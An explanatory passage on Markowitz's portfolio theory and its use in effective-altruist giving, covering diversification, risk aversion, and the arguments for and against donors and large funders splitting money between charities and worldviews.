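# Modern portfolio theory and the portfolio analogy in effective-altruist giving

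## What does Markowitz's theory say about spreading money?

Effective altruism is a movement and field of research whose members try to do the most good they can with limited money and time. Its donors choose between charities and between causes, the broad problems that charities work on, such as global health, farmed animal welfare, and AI safety (work to keep advanced AI systems from doing great harm). Some of these options have more certain results than others. Mosquito nets prevent a fairly predictable number of deaths from malaria, while a research grant may achieve nothing or a great deal. Investors face a similar choice between safe and risky assets, and donors have borrowed investors' terms, such as a "portfolio" of grants and "diversification", which means dividing resources among several options instead of putting them all into one.

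The vocabulary comes from modern portfolio theory, which began with *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952), an article by the American economist Harry Markowitz. He was 24 when it appeared (Fabozzi, Jacobs and Levy, 2024, *Editors' Introduction*), and the work later earned him a Nobel Prize. *Portfolio Selection* splits investing into two stages. The investor first forms beliefs about how assets will perform, then uses those beliefs to pick a portfolio. The article covers only the second stage.

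### Averages and spreads

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an asset that is equally likely to gain 30% or lose 10% over a year has an expected return of 10%. The variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their expected value. Both outcomes here are 20 percentage points from the expected return, so the variance is 0.20² = 0.04. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is 20% here. It is easier to read than the variance because it is in the same units as the return.

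The covariance of two assets is calculated by multiplying the first asset's difference from its expected return by the second's for each possible outcome, then taking the probability-weighted average of these products. Covariance is positive if the two assets tend to do well and badly together, and negative if one tends to do well when the other does badly. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which ranges from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 to +1 (exactly together).

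### The 1952 argument

Markowitz began by rejecting the rule that investors should simply maximise expected return. A portfolio's expected return is the average of its assets' expected returns, weighted by the share of money in each, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. An investor following the rule would therefore put everything into the asset with the highest expected return. If two assets tie for first place, either one will do, and so will any mixture of them. Different forecasts or discount rates can change which asset is best, but the rule never makes a mixed portfolio better than every unmixed one.

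Markowitz took this as a refutation. Diversification, he wrote, is "both observed and sensible", so a rule that fails to imply it must be rejected, both as a description of investors and as advice to them. The argument depends mostly on the word "sensible", since anyone who cared only about expected return would deny that diversifying was sensible. Markowitz supplied the premise in a later autobiographical essay for the Nobel Prize's website: "Investors diversify because they are concerned with risk as well as return." Hardly anyone would dispute this about people investing their savings, but it is less obvious about people giving money away. A donor who cares only about the expected amount of good has, on the face of it, a reason to give to only one charity.

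The economist John Burr Williams had already relied on the law of large numbers, the tendency of the average of many independent results to settle close to its expected value. On this view, the investor should spread money over all the assets that share the highest expected return, and would then receive that return almost for certain. Markowitz objected that the law does not apply to a portfolio of securities because their returns are "too intercorrelated", so some variance remains however many securities an investor buys. The portfolio with the highest expected return also does not necessarily have the lowest variance.

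Markowitz replaced both rules with a trade-off between expected return, which the investor wants, and variance, which the investor wants to avoid. A portfolio is efficient if no other available portfolio has a higher expected return without more variance, or a lower variance without less expected return. On a graph of risk against return, the efficient portfolios form a curve called the efficient frontier.

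Suppose asset A has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, asset B has 10% and 20%, and the two are uncorrelated. A mixture of 80% A and 20% B has an expected return of 6.8% and a standard deviation of 8.9%. Holding A alone is therefore inefficient, even for a cautious investor, because the mixture has a higher expected return and less risk. The efficient frontier runs from this mixture, which has the lowest variance, through riskier mixtures (half and half gives 8% and 11.2%) to B alone.

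A portfolio holding only the asset with the highest expected return is normally at the upper end of the efficient frontier, so Markowitz's rule allows it. The rule removes only portfolios for which another offers a higher expected return without more variance, or less variance without a lower expected return. Investors choose among the rest by deciding how much expected return they would give up for lower variance.

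### How much does spreading help?

For two assets, with shares of the money w₁ and w₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation ρ, the variance of the portfolio is

V = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

Correlation enters only in the last term. Suppose both assets have an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, and the investor puts half the money in each. At a correlation of 0, the last term disappears, the variance is 0.02, and the portfolio's standard deviation is 14.1%. At 0.5, it is 17.3%. At 1, it is 20%, so holding both assets is as risky as holding either one alone. The portfolio's expected return is 10% in all three cases.

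With more assets the same sum has many more terms. When N assets have the same standard deviation σ, every pair has the same correlation ρ, and the investor holds equal amounts of each, it simplifies to

V = σ²/N + (1 − 1/N)ρσ²

The first part is the risk specific to each asset, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second part comes from the assets moving together. It grows slightly with N and approaches ρσ², and adding more assets cannot reduce the portfolio's variance below that level. The table gives the portfolio's standard deviation when each asset has a standard deviation of 20%.

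| Number of assets | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 11.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 11.0% |

The middle column shows what would happen if Williams had been right. In the right-hand column, ten assets bring the standard deviation down to 12.2%, and the next ninety lower it by barely one more percentage point. In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976), Markowitz called this the "law of the average covariance". However many assets an investor holds, their tendency to move together limits how much diversification can reduce risk.

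The number of assets in a portfolio is a poor measure of how well it is diversified. In 1952, Markowitz gave the example of a portfolio of sixty railway securities, which he thought less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and several kinds of manufacturing, because firms in the same industry are more likely to do badly at the same time. Investors diversify better by adding assets that lose value for different reasons.

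### Who gains from a narrower spread

In the example of two equal assets, the expected return is 10% at every correlation, so the only benefit of mixing them is lower variance. Lower variance has value to a risk-averse person, who would give up some expected value for a narrower spread of outcomes, but not to a risk-neutral person, who cares only about expected value.

A common way to express the trade-off is to score each portfolio by its expected return minus (γ/2) times its variance, where γ measures the investor's risk aversion. If γ is 3, the single asset scores 0.10 − 1.5 × 0.04, or 4%, and the uncorrelated pair scores 7%. This investor would accept a sure return of about 4% in place of the single asset, but would want about 7% in place of the pair. If γ is 0, both score 10% and the investor is indifferent between them.

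Economists usually explain risk aversion with a utility function, a curve that shows how much each level of wealth is worth to a person. For most people the curve flattens as wealth grows, because the first $50,000 pays for food and housing and the next $50,000 for things that matter less. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their wealth, and a coin toss will leave them with either $50,000 or $150,000. Their expected wealth is $100,000, but their expected utility is the same as if they had about $93,300 for sure. They would therefore pay up to about $6,700 to swap the gamble for a guaranteed $100,000. They would pay nothing if the curve were a straight line.

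The link with variance is an approximation. Write u for the utility function, E for the expected value of wealth and V for its variance. When outcomes stay reasonably close to E, expected utility is about u(E) + ½u″(E)V, where u″ measures how the curve bends. If the curve flattens as wealth grows, u″ is negative and variance lowers expected utility, but if the curve is a straight line, u″ is zero and the variance term disappears. Risk aversion in this sense depends on what extra money does for the person who holds it. A donor's money is meant for other people, so an investor's utility curve cannot simply be applied to giving.

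### Limits within finance

Variance penalises good surprises as heavily as bad ones, a drawback that the approximation hides. For example, one asset might return nothing nine times in ten and 100% the tenth time, while another returns 20% nine times in ten and loses 80% the tenth time. Both have an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, so Markowitz's rule ranks them equally, though many people would strongly prefer one to the other. Markowitz noted in 1952 that a taste for lopsided outcomes might go with a propensity to gamble, and he recommended the rule for institutions that want to avoid gambling. In his 1959 book, also called *Portfolio Selection*, he gave a chapter to the semi-variance, which counts only outcomes below a chosen level.

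Another problem is that correlations can change. Markowitz acknowledged that his 1952 article simplifies by assuming fixed beliefs about probabilities. In a financial crisis, investors may sell many kinds of asset at once, so that prices that normally move separately fall together. If a crisis raised the correlation among the ten assets in the table from 0.3 to 0.8, the portfolio's standard deviation would rise from 12.2% to 18.1%, and the investor would lose most of the protection from diversification.

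The theory's most damaging limit is that nobody knows the inputs. A portfolio of 25 assets requires 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 correlations. Markowitz suggested starting from past data and adjusting the figures by judgement, but said he had read "only the first page of the first chapter" of the whole problem. Even ten years of past data give an imprecise estimate of an asset's expected return. If returns have a standard deviation of 20% a year and are independent from year to year, their ten-year average has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, nearly as large as the returns people are trying to estimate.

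DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal versus naive diversification*, measured how much this matters by comparing 14 methods of choosing a portfolio with equal division, which puts 1/N of the money in each of N assets. The 14 included Markowitz's own method and several designed to cope with estimation error. For each month in seven sets of monthly returns, the researchers estimated the inputs from the previous 60 or 120 months, computed each method's portfolio, and recorded its return in the following month. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by its standard deviation.

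None of the 14 methods was consistently better than equal division. *1/N*, the researchers' 2006 draft, shows that the theory itself was not at fault. On one set of American industry data, an investor who knew the true averages and correlations for the whole period would have had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, twice the 0.19 from equal division. Errors in estimating those values eliminated this advantage. To beat equal division, the plain Markowitz method would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

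An example from the same draft shows how small errors do so much harm. Two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The correct allocation is half in each. If the investor mistakenly puts the first asset's expected return at 9%, the formula gives an allocation of 635% of the money to the first asset and −535% to the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. Markowitz's original article excluded such short sales, and methods that forbid them did much better in the tests, though still not reliably better than equal division.

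In the best-known reply, *In Defense of Optimization*, Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) argued that short rolling samples often yield implausible expected returns, and that no method can do well with such forecasts. When they used longer samples, or even crude but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) restated the case under the same title and complained that the critics had treated five-year returns as forecasts. This is a little unfair to DeMiguel and colleagues, who also used ten-year windows and got much the same results. But DeMiguel and colleagues themselves calculated that ten years is far too short, so the two camps disagree less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest.

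Later data partly support each side. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. Again, no method won on every dataset, but the number of statistically significant wins on the Sharpe ratio rose from 5 to 19, which they attribute to more volatile markets. When they let the estimation window grow instead of discarding old months, the Sharpe ratio of Markowitz's plain method on the industry data rose from 0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.22 for equal division, as Kritzman and colleagues would have predicted. Markowitz's method still lost to equal division on a dataset of sectors in the S&P 500 share index.

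Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, proved that dividing money equally approaches the best possible Sharpe ratio as the number of assets grows, provided that a single common factor drives all returns and diversification can remove the remaining risks. Under those conditions, adding assets brings an equal portfolio closer to holding the factor itself. The proof no longer applies when there are several independent factors, and an investor who estimated the inputs well could then gain from unequal weights.

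## Should a donor spread gifts to reduce risk?

A donor who is risk-neutral about doing good follows the rule Markowitz rejected, which is to maximize expected return alone, and gives everything to the charity where the next dollar would do the most good on average. Giving some of the money to a second charity would lower that average unless that charity was exactly as good as the first.

### The case for a single charity

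In *Giving your all*, published in the online magazine *Slate*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued that someone who gives $100 to the aid charity CARE has judged it to be the best use of $100. He reasoned that the next $100 should go there too, because the first gift left the number of hungry children practically unchanged. By contrast, two hours of golf satisfy much of a person's need for exercise, so the next two may be better spent at the cinema, and an investor who has just bought Microsoft shares has less need of another technology company.

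The mathematics is short. Let U(x, y, z) be the good done when three charities have budgets of x, y and z. Small gifts of a, b and c increase it by about

aUₓ + bU_y + cU_z

where Uₓ is the good done by one more dollar at the first charity, and so on. With a fixed amount to give, the sum is largest when all of it goes to the charity with the highest of the three rates. Uncertainty about the charities makes no difference, since U can be an average over everything they might achieve. U can even include a penalty for risk in the total amount of good done. The penalty might change which charity comes first, but a small gift would still do best undivided.

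Landsburg's argument has two conditions. The first is that gifts are small compared with the charities' budgets, because larger gifts would change how much good each further dollar does. Brian Tomasik (2013), who writes about reducing suffering, therefore advises donors to concentrate on one charity when choosing among large ones that can easily expand, and to diversify among small start-ups. The second condition is that donors care only about the recipients. Landsburg tested this with the example of a donor who plans to give $100 to CARE today and $100 to a cancer charity tomorrow, then learns that Landsburg is also giving CARE $100. Few people would then skip CARE. But Landsburg's $100 does as much for hungry children as the donor's, so if his gift is no reason to switch to the cancer charity, neither is the donor's own first gift. Landsburg concluded that people who split their giving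 do it for their own satisfaction.

### Why donors split

In *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving*, the economist Clair Null tested donors' motives with 205 members of Kiwanis, Lions and Rotary clubs in California. They divided $100 of research money between their own club and three aid charities with similar missions: CARE, Mercy Corps and Oxfam America. Null paid out one randomly chosen decision. When gifts to the aid charities were matched dollar for dollar, 70% of the participants gave to all three.

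Null then changed the matching rates to 50 cents, $1 and $1.50. Of the 146 people who had given to more than one aid charity, only 11 moved everything to whichever of their charities now had the highest rate. Another 44 participants ignored the new rates. Even excluding those 44, participants gave up matching funds worth almost 25% of their gifts.

Risk aversion could explain this, and so could what economists call warm glow, the pleasure of giving itself, which a person may feel again with each charity. To separate the two, Null added a 20% chance that each charity's matching funds would not arrive, and sold guarantees against this at 12.5 cents for every 50 cents of matching. The expected loss was 10 cents, so a risk-neutral donor would not buy one. Null classed 29 people as risk-averse because they spread their gifts more evenly under the added risk or bought a guarantee. The other 60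 who had not concentrated their gifts did neither, and Null attributed their behaviour to warm glow.

Warm glow here partly serves as a category for behaviour that the other explanations don't cover. Over 80% of those who split their money divided it equally, which may just be a habit. Warm glow accounted for two thirds of the imperfect switching in the first group, but only slightly more than half in a second group of 191 laboratory volunteers. Landsburg's diagnosis therefore fits many donors, but a sizeable minority did seem to be managing risk.

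### Whose risk?

Suppose a donor is choosing between a charity that distributes mosquito nets and one that treats children for intestinal worms, and thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If the two chances are independent, giving to one charity leaves a 50% risk of achieving nothing, and splitting the gift cuts that risk to 25%. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) point out that this reasoning concerns the donor's own contribution. A donor averse to risk in the total amount of good in the world would have no such general reason to split. Greaves and her colleagues argue that aversion to risk in one's own difference conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better.

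Their main example is a coin toss. Jack Malde, a blogger on ethics and economics, retold it in a forum post, JKM (2022), in *Against philanthropic diversification*. With one of Malde's figures set at 1 unit of good, the case looks like this:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if the donor does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| World if the donor gives to charity A | 20 | 10 |
| World if the donor gives to charity B | 11 | 21 |
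| Difference made by giving to A | 10 | 10 |
| Difference made by giving to B | 1 | 21 |

Charity A is certain to make a difference of 10, while charity B is equally likely to make a difference of 1 or 21, which averages 11. A donor who is averse enough to risk in the difference they make will choose A. For example, if the donor values each difference at its square root, A has a value of 3.16 and B has an average value of 2.79.

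Yet B is clearly better for the world. Giving to A leads to a world worth 10 or 20, with equal chances, while giving to B leads to one worth 11 or 21, also with equal chances. B stochastically dominates A, meaning that it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some level. For instance, B is certain to reach at least 11, while A has only a 50% chance. The donor misses that B does most of its good when the world would otherwise be in a bad state, because they look only at the bottom two rows of the table.

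Malde inferred that people who want to do the most good should resist diversifying across charities or causes. The example does not support such a general conclusion, because neither option in it is a split. If the donor gives half to each charity, and each half-gift does half as much good, the world is worth 15.5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. B has a higher average, 16, but does not dominate the split, since B has only a 50% chance of reaching 15.5. Someone averse to risk in the total could reasonably prefer the split, although only because the gift is as large as the background risk. Michael St Jules, a commenter on the post, replied that donors could rule out dominated options first and then choose among the rest according to their dislike of risk. Malde answered with a more defensible claim, that the example had mainly lowered his confidence in risk aversion itself.

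Greaves and colleagues' second argument concerns what happens when several people share the attitude. Two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does a small harm, equivalent to, say, a tenth of a life. Each risky project has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and the two projects' outcomes are perfectly opposed, so if both donors choose the risky option, one will save four lives and the other none.

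If Rio and Renzo are each sufficiently risk-averse about the difference they make individually, each will choose to save 1.9 lives for certain over a gamble that saves 2 on average. Together they then save the equivalent of 3.8 lives, but they would have saved four for certain if both had gambled. Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat. Neither donor has made a factual mistake, and they can see that both gambling would have been better for the people they wanted to help. They would avoid the problem if they cared about risk in the difference they make together. But it is hard to see why the group should stop at two people, and extending it to everyone leads back towards caring about the state of the world.

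Greaves and colleagues suggest that the attitude may express a wish for a meaningful life, and they do not call it immoral. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck partly defends it in a 2024 essay for the Worldview Investigations Team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. People usually know far more about the difference a gift will make than about the total value of the world, so focusing on that difference might be a practical way to increase the total. Clatterbuck thinks diversified gifts are probably not stochastically dominated in most real cases, but doubts that diversifying reliably does the most good. The essay also asks whether making a difference could matter in itself. If a funder moved millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects with a 1% chance of being sentient, many observers would object that the money had almost certainly achieved nothing. Because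 they would be objecting to the risk that someone else makes no difference, a wish for meaning in their own lives cannot fully explain their objection.

### Buchak's defence of splitting

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends splitting gifts without relying on warm glow or on money doing less good as a charity grows. She treats a gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible improvements. She weights each improvement by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function describing the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a probability of one half gets a weight of one quarter, so the worse outcomes count for more.

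In Buchak's example, a donor has $200 to give to two charities. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity turns out to be the more effective kind, and 1 unit if not. Suppose each charity has a 50% chance of being the more effective kind, and r(p) = p². Giving everything to one charity does 2 units of good for certain, with a 50% chance of 2 more, so it scores 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 2.5. If the donor splits the money and the charities succeed independently, 2 units are still certain, with a 75% chance of at least 3 and a 25% chance of 4. Splitting therefore scores 2 + 0.75² + 0.25² = 2.625.

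| Gift | Units of good | Expected value | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 to one charity | 2 or 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| $100 each, charities succeed or fail together | 2 or 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| $100 each, charities independent | 2, 3 or 4 | 3 | 2.625 |
| $100 each, exactly one succeeds | 3 | 3 | 3 |

As in Markowitz's theory, the benefit of splitting depends on correlation, and a risk-neutral donor gets none. If the charities are independent, the donor in this example would prefer an even split to giving everything to the better charity, as long as the other's chance of success is above about 37%. At 37%, the donor gives up 0.13 of an expected 3 units of good in return for a narrower spread of outcomes.

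Buchak applies similar reasoning to ambiguity, where the donor cannot settle on a single probability. Suppose two charities each have a chance of success anywhere from 20% to 80%, and a very cautious donor judges each option by its lowest expected value. Giving everything to one charity scores 2.4 units. If exactly one of the charities will succeed, splitting guarantees 3 units. But if both chances could be 20% at once, splitting also scores 2.4 and has no advantage.

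All this assumes that nothing else in the world is uncertain. Buchak concedes that when other things are uncertain too, there are three situations in which a risk-averse donor may do better by giving to only one charity.

- One charity may act as insurance. If its vitamins protect people from a disease that may or may not be spreading, its gifts do most good when things are going badly, and a cautious donor should give it everything.
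- Background uncertainty may swamp the gift. Buchak draws here on a result by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. If one charity has a higher expected value, and the background is spread widely enough with sufficiently heavy tails (high enough chances of extreme outcomes), giving everything to that charity stochastically dominates splitting.
- Other donors may already have unbalanced the total. If they are giving at least $200 more to charity A than to charity B, the donor hedges everyone's combined bet by giving the whole $200 to B.

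The $200 example can illustrate the second exception. The standard deviation of the good done is 1 unit for a single charity and 0.71 for an independent split. If the rest of the world has an independent standard deviation of 1,000 units, the total has a standard deviation of 1,000.0005 with one charity and 1,000.00025 with the split. Tarsney's result is stronger because it covers the chance of reaching every possible level of goodness, so it applies to anyone who respects stochastic dominance, however cautious they are.

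The exceptions cover most cases for small donors. Two sizeable charities will rarely receive totals within $200 of each other, so under the third exception alone, most people who regard their options as equally good would have to give everything to the one with less money. Buchak replies that splitting still makes sense for sums large enough to outweigh the background, such as everyone's donations together, and that the background is less uncertain for someone who focuses on a single place or problem. Splitting also makes sense for people who care about what their own money achieves, but Greaves and colleagues criticise this attitude.

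James Snowden (2019) rejects the defence at an earlier step. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, he argues that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. There is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. An investor who accepts a lower average return gets a smaller chance of being poor. When a donor gives up 0.13 units of expected good, the recipients get less help on average, and it is hard to name anyone who benefits from the narrower spread of outcomes. Buchak can answer that a bad overall outcome matters more than a good one of the same size, but a small gift hardly affects the overall risk. Snowden thinks the best reasons for splitting apply to large grant-makers.

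In the earlier paper *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences...*, Snowden (2015) allowed one exception for individuals. A donor who might be discouraged by a failure could reasonably choose safer gifts in the short term to keep giving later.

### Do charitable bets compound?

Another argument for spreading gifts comes from repeated investment. *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines two shares whose results are independent. Each year, Tesla has a 95% chance of multiplying an investor's money by ten and a 5% chance of losing all of it. Google has a 50% chance of doubling the money and a 50% chance of returning it unchanged. Tesla has the higher expected value, at 9.5 times the investment compared with 1.5 times for Google. But someone who puts everything into Tesla every year has only about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after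 a century. The post concludes that effective altruists should put more weight on how uncorrelated their bets are.

A strictly risk-neutral investor would still put everything in Tesla, because that gives the highest average wealth across all possible futures, even though the average depends on a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. The post recommends looking at long-run growth instead, as the Kelly criterion does. This rule for sizing repeated bets maximises the average logarithm of wealth, so it never risks everything. For these two shares, it puts about 94% of the money in Tesla and 6% in Google each year. Avoiding ruin therefore requires holding some money back, but nearly all of it can stay in the best bet.

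A commenter objected that most grants do not work like this. A successful investment returns money to reinvest, but the benefits of a successful grant go to the people it helps. Someone who gives $1,000 from each year's salary will have another $1,000 to give next year even if this year's charity fails, so the results add up instead of multiplying.

The reply was that people and reputation compound, because able people and a good name attract more of both, and money and influence follow. This is plausible, and the argument applies to the endowment of a foundation that invests before it gives. It gives the movement a reason to avoid projects that could disgrace it and not to rely on a few sources of income. Another commenter thought that too much of the movement's money came from technology and cryptocurrency. But a malaria charity that turns out to be ineffective wastes only the money it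 received, unless the failure also makes it harder for the donors to raise more.

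## Why do large funders divide money between worldviews?

Landsburg's case for giving to a single charity assumes that the gift is small compared with the charity's budget. But Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, directed over $1 billion that year, and its grants can change how much good the next dollar does across a whole field. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

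In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained how the funder divides its money. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. The beliefs may be about facts, values, or method, such as how far to trust a calculation built on guesses. Worldview diversification means putting significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

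Coefficient Giving's current policy, *Worldview Diversification*, names four worldviews. Global Health and Wellbeing favours measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people. Global Catastrophic Risk focuses on preventing unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm. Scientific and Technological Progress favours research and innovation, whose benefits build on one another. The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to other species.

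### Not for fear of failure

Karnofsky and Coefficient Giving both reject the investor's reason for diversifying, which is to narrow the spread of outcomes. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk-neutral because a funder that achieves nothing suffers no special penalty comparable to an investor's bankruptcy. In its current policy, Coefficient Giving agrees that there is "no philanthropic equivalent to going bankrupt" and concludes that philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors.

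A risk-neutral funder has a strong case for concentrating its money, as Karnofsky showed with an example about chickens. GiveWell, which researches and recommends global health charities, estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages on egg farms spared over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, the equivalent of a year of hen life costs about one cent. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a human's should think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the foundation. The campaigns still do 100 times as much good if a human year is worth 100 hen years, but they do none if chickens do not suffer in a way that matters morally.

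Very few beliefs about chickens make the two options roughly equal. Even a 1% probability on the first view, with 99% on the last, makes the campaigns 100 times better in expectation. A funder who took this calculation at face value would stop buying mosquito nets.

Karnofsky did not take the calculation at face value, because most of its inputs were guesses and because he saw intelligent people who knew the arguments for each worldview and still rejected it. He preferred to weigh several ways of thinking rather than choose the worldview with the highest estimate, and so judged the plausible worldviews to be "in the same ballpark of expected value". His main argument for splitting money between them depends heavily on that judgement.

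He thought the policy made no sense for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. Coefficient Giving makes much the same exceptions for smaller donors and those with more conviction.

### When the next dollar does less

A large funder can run out of excellent projects in a cause and have to fund weaker ones. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose a funder has ten equal shares of money and ten worldviews. One share does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the other nine. At Karnofsky's rate, putting all ten shares into the best one yields 10 units, while an even split yields 5 + 9 = 14.

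The even split is not the best possible division, but finding a better one requires an assumption about the amounts in between. A simple choice is a power law, in which the value of the next dollar falls in proportion to s^(−η), where s is the amount already spent and η (eta) measures how fast returns diminish. If the first share does A units of good, s shares do

A × s^(1−η)

Karnofsky's guess means 10^(1−η) = 2, so η is about 0.70. The funder does the most good when the next dollar is worth the same in every worldview. If the best worldview gets a share s₁ of the money and each of the nine others gets s₂, that requires 5s₁^(−η) = s₂^(−η), or s₁/s₂ = 5^(1/η). At η = 0.70 the ratio is 10, so the best worldview gets 10 parts out of 19, or 53% of the money.

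The split is sensitive to η. Open Philanthropy once estimated η at about 0.38 for GiveWell's top charities, meaning that 10% more spending lowers the value of the next dollar by a little under 4%. If that figure applied to all ten worldviews, the best one would get 88% of the money.

| | η = 0.70 | η = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by giving everything to the best worldview | 10.0 | 20.8 |
| Good done by an even split | 14.0 | 14.0 |
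| Good done by the best division | 15.7 | 21.8 |
| Best worldview's share in that division | 53% | 88% |

In the right-hand column, the even split is much worse than concentrating, and the best division improves on concentrating by only 5%.

The power law is an illustration, since nobody has measured such a curve for most causes, but it has some theoretical support. The forum discussion *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives it by assuming that the money charities can absorb follows a Pareto distribution, with a little absorbed at very high cost-effectiveness and much more at lower levels. If a funder starts with the best projects and works down, the value of the next dollar then falls as a power law.

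A single η for every cause is harder to defend. Karnofsky saw little sign of diminishing returns in cash transfers to poor households, because there are so many such households. Returns can diminish much faster in research. In an earlier post about funding GiveWell's recommendations, Coefficient Giving gave the example of a research organisation whose first $10 million might be 2,000 times as effective as a benchmark and whose next $10 million only 500 times, because too few qualified researchers are looking for jobs. If returns follow a power law, those figures imply an η of about 0.68, close to Karnofsky's guess, though both are rough illustrations.

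Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument from diminishing returns works only for worldviews of fairly similar value. If the best one were 100 times as good as the others, rather than five times, it would receive 99% of the money even at η = 0.70. Diminishing returns therefore cannot justify much spending on mosquito nets if the calculation about chickens is even roughly right.

Diminishing returns can make a funder cautious about money without making it averse to risk in the good it does. In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin (2022), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, corrected his earlier summary, which had called it "totally rational" for a philanthropist to prefer a 10% chance of $15 billion to a certain $1 billion. He now leaned towards the certain billion. For the neglected causes in question, $15 billion would increase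 total funding two- to fivefold, and the last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first. But he would choose a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million, because $15 million spread over several years would add less than 1% to those fields' funding. A commenter, Misha Yagudin, would have gambled with the billions too, since he doubted that returns would fall steeply enough to justify the safe choice.

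### Values without a common scale

All these calculations put a hen's suffering, a child's life and a lower risk of catastrophe on one scale. Coefficient Giving doubts that such a scale exists; in other words, it suspects that these values are incommensurable. Some people weigh human and animal suffering equally, while others think this misses what is distinctively bad about human suffering, and more facts about hens would not settle the disagreement. Coefficient Giving therefore divides its money largely by how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that it will not maximise its impact by any single standard.

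This argument is more central now than it was in 2016, when Karnofsky put expected value first and raised incommensurability as a doubt about whether expected-value calculations made sense. The current policy calls the argument from moral philosophy "the most compelling case" and puts diminishing returns second, as a reason to divide money even if worldviews could be compared on a common scale. It also acknowledges that the philosophical position is controversial.

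To justify splitting its money, a funder needs a principle beyond incommensurability, for example that every credible worldview has a claim to some of the money. If helping hens and helping children can't be ranked against each other, the funder could give everything to either without making a mistake.

In 2016, Karnofsky offered an argument for dividing money between worldviews, using a version of the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. In his example, ten people with different values must agree on how to use money before they know which of them will have it, and ten times the money does twice the good. If the person who turns out to be rich spends everything on their own cause, that cause gets 2 units of good and the other nine get nothing. Each person has a one in ten chance of being rich, so each expects 0.2 units. If they agree in advance to share equally, each gets 1 unit for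 certain. The rich person gets half the good they could have had, but everyone's expected good beforehand is five times higher. Each person judges the outcome by their own values, so the argument doesn't require comparing one person's units with another's.

The agreement still depends on diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, each person would expect 1 unit with or without the agreement, and only the risk-averse would want to sign. The result also depends on who takes part, so counting concern for chickens and concern for fish as two worldviews would double the animals' share.

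In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed dividing capital into "buckets" for different worldviews. The size of each bucket would depend on how likely its worldview was to be right, how much was at stake if it was, and "fairness agreements" between worldviews. The current policy does not mention the veil of ignorance, so it better explains why no worldview gets all the money than why each should get a share.

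Another argument for splitting comes from statistics. The minimax regret rule selects the division that minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. If one cause could do between 0 and 30 units of good and another between 0 and 10, with no diminishing returns, a funder following the rule would put 75% of the money into the first and 25% into the second. But the upper limits are guesses, and a risk-neutral funder has no reason to adopt such a cautious rule.

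### Budgets that never move

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objected to giving each cause a fixed amount of money every year. The table illustrates the problem with invented numbers for the good that $1 million more or less would do in each cause, counted in that cause's own units.

| | Global health | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 2 |
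| Year 2 | 5 | 6 |

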